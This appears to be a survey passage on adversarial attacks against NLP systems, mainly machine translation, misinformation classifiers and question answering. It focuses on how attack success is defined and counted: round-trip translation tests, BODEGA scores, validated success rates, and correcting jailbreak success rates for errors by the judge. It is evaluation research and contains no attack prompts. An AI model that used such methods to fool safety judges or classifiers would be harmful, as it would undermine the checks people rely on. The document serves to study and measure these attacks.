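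The raters compared each translation with its own source sentence, but nobody asked them whether the rewritten source still meant the same as the original. One published example suggests that it may not. A sentence about Meghan's attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" became one about "slumming it with the common folk", which means mixing with ordinary people rather than selling luxury to them. The lower ratings are still evidence of worse translations, because the scoring did not rely on the original sentence's reference translation, but they do not show that the attack kept the source meaning. The attacked systems, NLLB and a smaller model from the OPUS family, were also several years old.

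*Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and several Qwen models. It avoided the problem of source similarity by leaving the source sentence, and therefore its meaning, unchanged. Instead, it altered a note explaining an idiom, of the kind a system might retrieve from the web. The Finnish "kankkulan kaivoon" means "down the drain", but the false note might give "to Kankkula's well" or even "to good use". The models often adopted such meanings, and models that reason at length before answering were no better at correcting the errors. However, a human translator who did not know the idiom might trust the false note too.

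This study also tested whether COMET detects when a translation loses an idiom's meaning. Three linguists rated 50 examples for each of three language pairs. COMET's correlation with their ratings was 0.42 for Finnish, 0.32 for Japanese and 0.57 for French. GPT-4o-mini, which scored only whether the translation conveyed the idiom's meaning, reached 0.92, 0.83 and 0.78. It had an advantage because it was given the correct meaning and the same instructions as the linguists. For an attack aimed at one phrase, asking directly about that phrase measured damage to the translation much better than a general quality score did.

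## Translation attacks that may change the source meaning

Even a supposed synonym can change a sentence's meaning, so requiring edits to preserve the source meaning rules out many of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drop this requirement in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*. They object that the criterion of Michel and colleagues compares the translation of the edited sentence with the reference translation of the original. If the edit changes the meaning, the correct translation changes too, so the criterion penalizes a system that translates the edited sentence correctly.

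### A correct translation scored as a failure

In one Chinese example, the chairperson of a conference says that "high and new technologies" have promoted development in Asia, Europe and America. A word-substitution attack made three replacements, after which the sentence credited "the high-level leadership" with promoting growth. The English translation changed to match. It omitted America both before and after the attack, so the attack did not cause that error.

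The BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the two English outputs have a BLEU score of 49.83 with each other, and the two Chinese sentences have 61.34, so the output changed only a little more than the input did. With BLEU as the similarity measure for both languages, Michel and colleagues' test would add the similarity of the Chinese sentences (0.61) to the relative drop in the score against the reference (0.93). The sum, 1.54, is far above the threshold of 1, so the attack would count as a success.

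The score drops sharply because BLEU depends heavily on long matching sequences. The first output shares a run of ten words with the reference, ending in "promoted the development of", while the second shares no run longer than two words. A reference written for the altered sentence would share a run of nine words with the second output. A plain BLEU calculation gives about 36 for the first output against the old reference and about 34 for the second output against the new one. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from scoring the second output against the wrong reference.

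The objection applies more to the scores than to the principle of preserving meaning. Zhang and colleagues call the change a synonym substitution, but "leadership" is not a synonym for "technologies", and a careful judge of meaning would have rejected the edit. However, better synonyms would not remove the problem. "Growth" is close in meaning to "development", but a good translator may still choose a different English word for it, which lowers the score against the old reference.

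### Two definitions side by side

Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier work in one definition and propose another based on round-trip translation. In the table, f(x) is the system's translation of x, y is the reference translation, and S is a similarity score from 0 to 1 (they use BLEU). A backward model g translates the output back into the source language, giving x̂ = g(f(x)) for the original sentence and x̂′ = g(f(x′)) for the altered one.

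| Requirement | Definition 1 | Definition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is small | ‖x′ − x‖ < ε | ‖x′ − x‖ < ε |
| The system handles x well | S(f(x), y) ≥ γ | S(f(x), y) ≥ γ and S(x, x̂) ≥ δ |
| The system handles x′ badly | S(f(x′), y) < γ′, where γ′ < γ | S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′) ≥ α |

- **ε** limits the size of the edit. The notation comes from images, and the definitions do not say how to measure the distance between two sentences. In the experiments, the attacks replaced 20% of the words.
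- **γ** is the minimum quality for the translation of the original, much like the condition that a classifier must label x correctly.
- **γ′** is the score below which the translation of the altered sentence counts as bad. A lower value makes the first definition stricter.
- **δ** is how well the original must survive the round trip. If x itself came back garbled, a garbled x′ would be no evidence against the edit.
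- **α** is how much worse x′ must survive than x. A higher value makes the second definition stricter.

Because S cannot be negative, a difference of at least α already requires S(x, x̂) to be at least α, so the threshold δ has an effect only if it exceeds α.

Definition 2 compares x′ with its own reconstruction, so it needs no reference translation of the altered sentence. If the system translates the sentence about leadership correctly and the backward model returns it intact, the attack is correctly counted as a failure. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the same idea to check whether the changes TransFool caused in the output only reflected the edit to the source or came from worse translation. English sentences translated into French and back scored 0.81 before the attack and lower after it, which they took as evidence that the attack had damaged the translations.

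### A reversal that leaves the translation unchanged

Definition 2 can also detect an error that Definition 1 always misses. In a case reported in October 2020, Google Translate translated "John Biden just won the election" and "John Biden just lost the election" into the same Chinese sentence, which said that he had won. (The paper prints "win" for "won".) Someone who read only the Chinese would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. A classifier makes the equivalent error when it keeps its label even though the correct label has changed.

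This cannot be an attack under Definition 1. The two outputs are identical, so they have the same score against the old reference, and that score cannot be both at least γ and below γ′. It also fails the test used by Michel and colleagues, which requires the sum of source similarity and the drop in target similarity to exceed 1. The drop here is zero, and source similarity cannot exceed 1.

For Definition 2, suppose the backward model translates the Chinese accurately. Both sentences then come back as "John Biden just won the election". The original has survived perfectly, so S(x, x̂) = 1. The altered sentence differs from its reconstruction in one word out of six, and BLEU counts the matches as follows:

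| Length of sequence | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| 3 words | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 words | 0 of 3 | 0 |

BLEU multiplies these shares, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The difference in Definition 2 is then 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value. The result would have been the same if the round trip had returned an unrelated sentence.

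Many BLEU programs avoid this by smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small positive number. One common method, exponential smoothing, treats the first zero as half a match. The last share becomes 0.5/3, or about 0.17, and the score becomes

(5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4 × 1/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.38

With smoothing, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.62, which is still large but doesn't measure how serious the error is. If the round trip had made a harmless change to the original sentence, returning "clinched" instead of "won", the BLEU score would also have been 0 without smoothing and 0.38 with it. The definition identifies the election example correctly mainly because the sentence is short and the wrong word is near the middle.

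A longer sentence shows the opposite problem. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that Google Translate had briefly turned "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into a Chinese sentence with "happy" instead of "sad". Nobody had altered the sentence as an attack, and users who could read both languages noticed the error. But one can treat it as an attack by assuming that the system translates the "happy" version correctly and then changing "happy" to "sad" in the source. The source meaning changes, but the translation still has "happy".

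With an accurate backward model, the Hong Kong sentence comes back with "happy" in place of "sad". The two English sentences each have 11 words and differ only in the third, so some n-grams of every length BLEU counts still match. BLEU is about 0.74 with or without smoothing, only 0.26 below a perfect score. With α = 0.5, the election sentence would count as an adversarial example and the Hong Kong sentence would not, though both translations state the opposite of the source.

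Another test for such errors needs neither a backward model nor BLEU. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes PatInv, which replaces a word with a non-synonym or removes a meaningful phrase, then flags a possible error if the translation stays exactly the same. This catches the election example, but it would miss a reversal if the system also changed an unrelated word in the output. It can also raise false alarms. For example, "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" have the same correct translation in Finnish, which uses one pronoun for both.

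### When the backward model makes the mistake

Either the system under attack or the backward model can cause a poor round-trip translation. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, give an example in which an edit changes the Chinese word for "huge" to one for "light". The system under attack translates the edited sentence well, but the backward model garbles that translation. Under Definition 2, the error would be wrongly attributed to the system under attack.

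Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using a very strong backward model. For Chinese, they gave it extra training on the test sets that contained the sentences they attacked, and it reached an average BLEU score of 82.94. But this may have made the comparison less fair, because the model had been trained on the original sentences and not on the altered ones. It would probably reconstruct the originals better even if the system under attack translated both equally well.

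The attack also searched for the words that produced the largest difference in round-trip scores. This search exploits a weakness in either the forward or the backward translation model. On a Transformer, the standard type of network for translation, the attack lowered the average round-trip score by 57.51 points from 62.12. It is unclear how much of that loss came from the backward model.

Zhang and colleagues also passed altered sentences designed against an older network to Baidu Translate. The round-trip score was 18.61, compared with 41.81 for the originals, which they interpret as the attack transferring to another system. But both experiments used the same backward model, so sentences that exploited its weaknesses would also have scored badly with Baidu.

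Lai and colleagues therefore add a second round trip that starts from the target side. It takes the output f(x′), translates it back with g and then forward again with f. The two tests measure relative losses:

d_src = (S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′)) / S(x, x̂)

d_tgt = (S(y, ŷ) − S(f(x′), f(x̂′))) / S(y, ŷ)

where ŷ = f(g(y)) is the reference after its own round trip. An altered sentence counts as an authentic adversarial example if d_src is above one threshold and d_tgt is below another. In other words, the source sentence must survive badly while the output survives well. Since the second trip begins with the same backward translation that ended the first, a good result suggests that the backward model is not to blame.

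Lai and colleagues distinguish three ways the first round trip can fail. The last column shows what the second round trip should do in each case.

| Forward translation of x′ | Backward translation | Real error by the attacked system? | Expected result of the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | Yes | Kept |
| Bad | Bad | Yes | Usually removed |
| Good | Bad | No | Usually removed |

The election example belongs in the first row. The system translates "lost" into the Chinese for "won", the backward model returns "won", and the system then produces the same Chinese sentence again. The second trip changes nothing, so the example is kept.

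The second row is a problem because the test removes a genuine error whenever the backward model also fails. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also lose genuine examples when the backward model translates correctly. The second trip ends with another translation by the system under attack, and an error in that step raises d_tgt. They expect this to affect only a few examples but do not measure it.

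The paper says that the second trip filters out 10% of the examples as fake. This figure applies to English–French. Its counts for all three language pairs are as follows:

| Language pair | After one round trip | After two | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 1,639,661 | 1,466,756 | 10.5% |
| English–German | 2,670,044 | 2,336,285 | 12.5% |
| Chinese–English | 1,236,485 | 956,308 | 22.7% |

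These are the shares that failed the test. The shares that were really false may differ, and nobody read the removed examples to check. The number of examples that reach the second test also depends on the first threshold. For Chinese–English, a relative loss of just over 1% was enough, and 99% of the training sentences produced an example that met that threshold. The other two language pairs required a loss of more than 50%.

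The double test can also accept a sentence that both models translated correctly. Suppose the system renders "John Biden just lost the election" correctly in Chinese, and the backward model returns "John Biden has just lost the election". The extra "has" lowers BLEU to 0.49. If the original sentence came back word for word, d_src is 0.51, which passes even the stricter threshold. The system would probably translate both English versions into the same Chinese sentence, so the second round trip would return its input unchanged. The example would then count as authentic although neither model made a mistake. A second round trip helps identify which model caused a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference is an error.

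The evidence that the filter helps is indirect. Lai and colleagues trained translation systems on the examples and tested the systems on English–French texts with real typing errors and slang. Training on examples that had passed one round trip gave a BLEU score of 35.73, and training on those that had passed both gave 36.36.

They needed correct translations of the altered sentences for training, which led them to a more direct solution to the changed-reference problem. Whenever one language model replaced a phrase in the source, another replaced the matching phrase in the reference. For example, when a Chinese sentence changed from supporting the government's measures to opposing them, "support" in the English reference became "oppose". This works well in the published examples. But if the second model picks the wrong English phrase, the new reference is wrong, and a correct translation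 is again counted as a failure.

### Texts rewritten to be hard to translate

Two papers from 2026 move further away from the original sentence. Their aim is to build harder tests, because current systems get nearly perfect scores on the usual ones. In the September paper, Zogaj and colleagues calculated the main reward for their rewriting model from Q, the estimated quality of a sentence's translation:

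reward = 5 × (Q(x) − Q(x′)), limited to the range from −2 to 2

A rewrite succeeds if its translation gets a lower quality estimate than the original's translation, even if the system translated the original badly. Raters gave low scores to translations of the originals, which suggests that many of these sentences were hard to translate before anyone rewrote them.

The attack also only loosely requires the rewrite to keep the original's meaning. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the meaning as much as possible, but the paper calls faithfulness "not an explicit objective". The similarity reward is mainly meant to prevent degenerate text. In an earlier version, the reward increased as the rewrite got closer to the original, but the model then made only minimal edits and its output degenerated sooner.

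Rewarding grammar and similar length, and penalizing rewrites less than half or more than twice as long as the original, was not enough to keep the text natural. One original sentence was "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool." After 2,000 training steps, the model wrote that Guinness "gets its mojo whacked", which is odd but readable. After 3,000 steps, it just repeated "high-five", which received the lowest quality estimates of all the published versions. The researchers had to choose when to stop training, and they chose step 2,000 by checking grammar, naturalness and variety.

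Even at that point, human and automatic ratings disagreed. A language model rated the rewrites as more natural than the originals, at 87 against 82 out of 100, while human ratings fell from 67 to 60. The rating model was the same model that produced the rewrites, but before the researchers trained it for that task, so the two versions may have shared some preferences.

In the August paper, the original is only a starting point. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, use Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how good its translations will be. Their search works as follows:

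1. It calculates which word replacements would most reduce the predicted quality.
2. It tries many of them and keeps the best candidates, plus a few random ones to maintain variety.
3. It repeats this, with a grammar classifier steering it towards acceptable sentences.
4. In one version, a second search then replaces more words to make the text more predictable to a language model.

That version turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". An intermediate stage was near-gibberish about a "bone sensitive shopping duo". Nothing requires the final text to keep the original meaning. The attack starts from a real sentence only because that makes it easier to end up with a grammatical one.

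Kalikman and colleagues define success as lower average translation quality. They tested 200 texts with three systems and five target languages, and scored the translations with xCOMET, a learned metric used here without reference translations. Thirteen people also rated a smaller sample from 1 to 5. The single-search version of the attack replaces only whole words.

| Texts | xCOMET | Perplexity | Grammar (human) | Plausibility (human) | Translation quality (human) |
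|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.93 | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Single search | 0.86 | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two searches | 0.82 | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

People found much more damage in the English texts than in their translations. After two searches, the grammar rating was 1.6 points lower, while translation quality was only 0.4 points lower, with overlapping margins of error. The damage did not show up in perplexity at all, because the second search had optimised that measure.

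In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, replacing two words at random with common English words lowered xCOMET to about 0.75, averaged over the same systems and languages. By this measure, random replacement produced harder texts than the optimised search did. It's easy to make a text hard to translate by making it nonsensical, so a low score has little value unless the text still makes sense.

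In some published errors, the attack may have changed the source meaning. The single search changed a polite closing line to "it was my cable to assist you today", and a system translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram". A careful human translator could not do much better, because the English has no clear meaning. The sentence resembles a review so heavily edited that it no longer has a correct label. A better example is "a sorry investment", which a reader can understand as a bad investment. The Spanish translation described the investment as having initially seemed like a failure, which adds something that is not in the source.

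### Difficult or adversarial

Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, distinguish adversarial examples from difficult texts. They describe an adversarial example as a small, often imperceptible change that makes a system fail on a text it would otherwise translate easily, but a difficult text doesn't have to be an altered version of an easy one. Their method produces difficult texts by having a language model rewrite a sentence up to ten times after seeing how the system translates each version.

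They then gave some of these texts to professional translators. In every comparison, human translations of the generated texts also scored lower than human translations of ordinary ones. Annotators marked some texts as untranslatable, most of which the language model had written without starting from a real sentence. If people also struggle to translate a text, a system's bad translation of it is weak evidence of a fault specific to that system.

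By this standard, the rewrites from Zogaj and colleagues are a mixed case. Each can be compared with an original, but the original may already have been hard to translate, and the rewrite may have a different meaning. For Kalikman and colleagues, "adversarial" describes the search method more than the resulting text. Their search directly attacks Sentinel, the difficulty estimator. If Sentinel rates an easy sentence as hard, the search has found an error in Sentinel, but not necessarily in the translation system.

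Even without an original sentence, a test can require systems to fail where a person would succeed. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 difficult inputs from contributors, who also wrote a correct translation of each input and one or more rules for judging other translations. Contributors saw translations from up to ten systems, and all but two of the ten had to break at least one rule, while the human translation had to satisfy them all. A second person checked that an expert translator could satisfy the rules given the same input.

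One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the nurses must be men to hold this record. The sentence is natural, and a Czech speaker can translate it correctly. The rule for judging the translation is based on this sentence's own meaning, so there is no outdated reference to worry about.

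The contributors' translations are almost guaranteed to pass the rules, since the same person wrote both. As an independent check, 22 annotators rated a sample. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.0. With the rules in view, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1. The human translations scored higher both times, but their lead grew from 4.4 to 22.7 points when annotators knew which error to look for.

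Automatic estimates were much less reliable on these inputs. A reference-free version of COMET gave the human translations a score of 60.4, lower than it gave any of the 29 systems. The contributors had selected inputs on which systems fail, so this is a particularly hard test for a metric. But the two papers on rewritten texts also look for unusual inputs, and both rely mainly on reference-free estimates. Some of the low scores they report may be for correct translations of strange sentences.

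Having the original sentence can still help locate the cause of a translation error. If the nurses shared the women's record, the feminine Czech noun would be correct, so changing "women's" to "men's" should change the noun, just as changing "won" to "lost" should change the Chinese verb. A system that translates the first version correctly but keeps the feminine noun in the second has failed to respond to that one word. With only the second version, a reader could tell that the translation is wrong but not which part of the sentence caused the error.

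## Counting successful attacks

Whatever a definition requires of a single example, papers usually sum up an attack on a whole collection of texts in a percentage. Researchers use several, and they have different denominators:

- **Attack success rate** is the number of texts for which the attack found an example counted as successful, divided by the number of texts attacked. The attacked texts are normally those that the victim model classified correctly.
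- **Accuracy after attack** is the share of all texts, including those the model got wrong from the start, that it still classifies correctly once every successful altered text has replaced its original.
- **Validated success rate** has the same denominator as the attack success rate, but it counts only altered texts that also pass a check of their meaning or label.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack flips its prediction on 720 of those 900. People then read the 720 altered reviews and find that the original label is still correct for 288 (40%).

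| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| Accuracy after attack | (900 − 720) / 1,000 | 18% |
| Validated success rate | 288 / 900 | 32% |
| Accuracy after attack, valid examples only | (900 − 288) / 1,000 | 61.2% |

A paper could report 72% by dividing the 720 flips by all 1,000 reviews. It could also report the 40% of flips that were valid, but that figure measures the quality of the altered texts rather than how often the attack works. An attack that flipped ten reviews, eight of them validly, would score 80% on this measure but have a validated success rate below 1%.

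The 32% is a lower limit on the success rate the attack could achieve, because many searches stop at their first flip, valid or not. For the other 432 reviews, the search stopped at an invalid text, although a few more substitutions might have produced a valid one. If a longer search found valid flips for 90 of them, the rate would rise to 42%. Running the validity check during the search avoids this problem, but the search can then succeed by finding invalid texts that the checker wrongly accepts.

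### Two searches under equal constraints

An attack combines a search method with a set of constraints, and a new attack often changes both. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but it also required less similarity between a word and its substitute, so its higher rate may have come from accepting worse substitutes rather than from a better search method.

Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches under the same constraints. TextFooler's greedy search ranks words by their importance to the prediction and replaces them in that order. GeneticAttack keeps a group of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. Both searches attacked BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, first under TextFooler's own constraints and then under the strict ones fitted to human ratings.

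| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Loose | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search did better in both comparisons, which reverses the published ranking. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. Changing the search method changed the success rate by at most 3.9 points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by more than 80 points.

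The evidence that GeneticAttack searches better than TextFooler is weaker than the evidence about constraints. Its lead under strict constraints is only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Its lead under loose constraints is larger, but the same paper also reports a different success rate for TextFooler on this collection, 86.6%, and the gap between the two TextFooler figures is larger than GeneticAttack's lead.

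GeneticAttack also needed about 42 times as many queries as TextFooler under loose constraints and over 160 times as many under strict ones. An attacker limited to 100 queries per review might therefore do better with TextFooler. A paper that reports a success rate should also report the query count and the constraints.

### Rates before and after an entailment test

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) shows how far an attack's success rate can fall when the final check is stricter than the search. Its attacks targeted question answering rather than classification or translation. The victim model received a question and a document to answer it from, and an attack succeeded if a reworded question with the same meaning led to an answer that was not faithful to the document.

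One attack, GCG, replaced words in the question and discarded versions whose cosine similarity to the original was too low. After the search, another language model checked whether the original and final questions entailed each other. The table shows the success rates against Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from 2025.

| Minimum cosine similarity | Before the entailment test | After the entailment test |
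|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 14.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The strictest minimum gave the lowest rate before the test and the highest after it. A likely reason is that a loose minimum allows the search to end on a question with a different meaning, while a strict one limits it to closer rewordings.

Each row probably covers only about 15 questions, because every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/14 or 1/15. In that case, 6.7% is one question and 20% is three. A fall from 15 successes to one is still large, but a difference of two questions is too small to show which minimum is best. With a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, the validated rates at 0.75 and 0.99 were almost the same, at 15.4% and 16.7%.

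The study defines the rejection rate as the share of initial successes that fail the entailment test. With a minimum entailment score of 0.99, the success rate fell from 80% to 20%, so the rejection rate by this definition is 75%. The study instead reports 60%, the drop in percentage points, which is a share of all attacked questions.

The formula for accuracy after attack has a similar problem. It counts an answer as correct only if the answer is faithful and the reworded question is equivalent to the original. Read literally, this penalises the model whenever the attack produces a question that isn't equivalent. In the invented case of 1,000 reviews, accuracy would be at most 18%, although only 288 of the 720 flips were valid. Most of the published figures fit the more sensible rule that a rejected rewording is a failed attack. For example, Gemma answered 76% of questions about financial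 documents faithfully before the GCG attack. The attack's validated success rate was 21.1%, and removing that share of the 76% leaves 60%, the published accuracy after attack.

Some doubtful examples may still have passed the test. One published GCG attack changed "the total number of shares of common stock" in a question to "the total number per share of common stock". The model replied that it was unable to answer, which is reasonable because the changed question has no clear meaning.

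### BODEGA and other composite scores

A validated success rate requires a pass mark for similarity or a yes-or-no verdict on each text. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, avoid both. They argue that no similarity threshold can guarantee that a text keeps its correct label, especially in a task as subtle as judging credibility. Their benchmark, BODEGA, tests attacks on misinformation classifiers and gives each altered text a score from 0 to 1:

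score = confusion × semantic × character

- **Confusion** is 1 if the classifier's prediction changed and 0 if it did not.
- **Semantic** is the similarity in meaning according to BLEURT, averaged over matching parts of the two texts.
- **Character** is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text.

An attack's overall score is its average score over all attacked texts, with each failure scored as zero. Untargeted attacks include texts that the classifier had already misclassified, so changing a wrong prediction to the correct one can count as a success. The benchmark's targeted attacks start only from misinformation that the classifier had detected.

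In one example, a classifier correctly detected propaganda in a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left". The attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier no longer detected any. This takes six edits in a 131-character sentence, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If the BLEURT score were 0.90, the total would be about 0.86. The new word presents the hysteria as a reason instead of an obstacle, but the loaded phrase remains, so the propaganda label probably still fits.

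A product has an advantage over the sum used for translation attacks, because a text with no similarity to the original scores zero however much damage it causes. Unlike a pass-or-fail count, it also distinguishes a barely acceptable text from an excellent one. But quite different attacks can get nearly the same product. The table shows two attacks on a rumour detector, with figures from Fazla and colleagues.

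| Attack | BODEGA score | Predictions changed | Semantic | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.55 | 71% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| BeamAttack | 0.54 | 87% | 0.69 | 0.83 |

BeamAttack fooled the detector much more often, but OpenFact kept its texts closer to the originals. Przybyła and colleagues recommend reporting the components as well, which would show this difference.

However, the components cannot show whether the altered texts are valid. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, each text consists of evidence followed by a claim. One text pairs evidence of David Bowie's worldwide sales with the false claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica". If an attack changes "only" to "also" and the classifier stops labeling the claim false, the classifier has not made an error, because the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

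The character score for this change would be about 0.98, because only four of roughly 185 characters differ. The semantic score is the average of the scores for the evidence and the claim. The unchanged evidence should score about 1, so even if BLEURT gave the claim only 0.5, the average would be 0.75. The total would be about 0.73, which is high for an invalid example. BLEURT's training included contradictions, which should lower its score for such reversals, but averaging with the evidence score halves any reduction.

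The competition that Fazla and colleagues entered compared BODEGA scores with human judgments of meaning. In *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab*, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2024) ranked six teams by their average score over all tasks and classifiers. For each team, two annotators then judged each of 100 successful fact-checking examples, and a third settled disagreements.

| Team | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
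|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 96% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 99% |

The human ranking is almost the reverse of the automatic one. MMU_NLP and SINAI used homoglyphs, which are characters that look like the originals but have different computer codes. A reader may not notice the swap, but BLEURT may treat the result as an unfamiliar word and lower the semantic score.

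The two columns measure different things. The human figures cover only successful examples from one task, so a team that fooled a classifier once, with a perfect paraphrase, could score 100%. A validated success rate would combine the two kinds of information. TextTrojaners, the team of Fazla and colleagues, fooled the main fact-checking classifier every time and had a BODEGA score of 0.82. If 7% of these examples preserved the meaning, the validated success rate was about 7%. An attack whose examples were 99% valid would beat that by fooling the classifier on 8% of texts.

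### Correcting a rate for judge error

When a language model decides which examples count, its mistakes affect the success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes a correction based on the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted cases that people confirm:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

This March 2026 study examined jailbreaks, attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Its judges decided whether replies were harmful, not whether two texts had the same meaning, but the same arithmetic applies to validity.

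In the earlier example, 288 of the 720 flipped reviews are valid. Suppose a language model accepts 300 of the 720 as valid, for a reported rate of 300/900, or 33.3%. If people check a sample of the accepted reviews and find that 80% are valid, the corrected rate is 33.3% × 0.80, or 26.7%.

This is below the true rate of 32%, because the judge also rejected 48 valid reviews. To include them, people must check a sample of the 420 rejected reviews too, where they would find that about 11.4% are valid:

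300 × 0.80 + 420 × 0.114 ≈ 288

*A Coin Flip for Safety* could not make this second correction, because people labelled only replies that an automatic judge had classified as harmful. Labelling the rest would have been too expensive, since one attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request and most attempts failed. An attack on a text classifier usually returns one altered text per original, so labelling a sample of the rejected texts is affordable.

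Precision also has to be measured separately for each attack, because multiplying every rate by the same number would lower them all without changing their ranking. In the study's main comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. This attack generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so it also selects for the judge's mistakes.

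On average, the four judges tested in the study were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. They are probably more accurate in general, because the test contained only replies that another judge had already called harmful, which left out the easy refusals.

The study also recommends collecting several accepted outputs instead of stopping at the first. If each output independently has a 30% chance of being a genuine success, five outputs give an 83% chance of at least one. A text attack could likewise return several altered versions of a review for people to read. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a judge that wrongly accepts one version is likely to wrongly accept similar ones.

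Some attacks need two judgments for each success, so errors in either one affect the count. Sharma and colleagues used one language model to judge whether the questions were equivalent and whether the answer was unfaithful. Two people labeled a sample of 150 examples. Against their labels, the judge's precision was 81.5% and 89.3% for equivalence, and 75.0% and 86.8% for unfaithful answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, between 61% and 78% of the reported successes are genuine, and the highest success rate against GPT-5-mini would fall from 70.3% to between 43% and 54%. These estimates are rough because the sample was not limited to successful attacks and the calculation ignores successes that the judge missed.

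### Invalid examples as training data

Developers also train models on altered texts to make them more robust. The usual method, adversarial training, combines the model's error on the original text with its error on the altered one:

(1 − α) × error(x, y) + α × error(x′, y)

The number α sets the weight of the altered text. Both terms of the loss use the same label y, so if the attack has changed the correct answer, the model is trained to give a wrong one. For example, a review that TextFooler has changed from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" would still be labelled negative in the training data.

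Michel and colleagues measured the effect on their French–English translation system. They trained one version on sentences in which any word could replace another, and a second on sentences with swapped letters, which are more likely to keep their meaning. The training data contained only altered sentences when α = 1, and also included the originals when α = 0.5. The last column gives the trained system's relative drop in chrF under a letter-swap attack, so lower is better.

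| Training | chrF on unaltered text | Drop under letter-swap attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60% |
| Any-word replacements, α = 1 | 53.39 | 25.67% |
| Letter swaps, α = 1 | 55.60 | 15.72% |
| Any-word replacements, α = 0.5 | 55.55 | 24.92% |
| Letter swaps, α = 0.5 | 55.88 | 16.08% |

Training only on any-word replacements lowered the French system's score on unaltered text by 2.28 points, while training only on letter swaps barely lowered it. German and Czech showed the same pattern, losing about three points with any-word replacements and half a point with letter swaps. Michel and colleagues think the likely cause is training pairs in which the reference no longer translates the altered source. Including the original sentences in training almost removed the loss in French, presumably because the system then also learned from correct pairs.

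The last column is weaker evidence that valid examples help, because the test attack swapped letters and only one system had been trained on that kind of error. Training on any-word replacements might have helped more against a different attack.

When Morris and colleagues trained BERT on altered reviews, stricter constraints on the alterations did not significantly improve its robustness. The stricter attack may have produced too few examples to help, since its examples made up only 8% of the enlarged training set, compared with 43% for TextFooler's.

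Robustness also depended heavily on chance. When Morris and colleagues trained five models on each dataset, robustness varied considerably between models, and even between stages of training the same model. The TextFooler study had reported that adversarial training improved robustness, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had found no effect. Morris and colleagues suggest that the TextFooler study may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.
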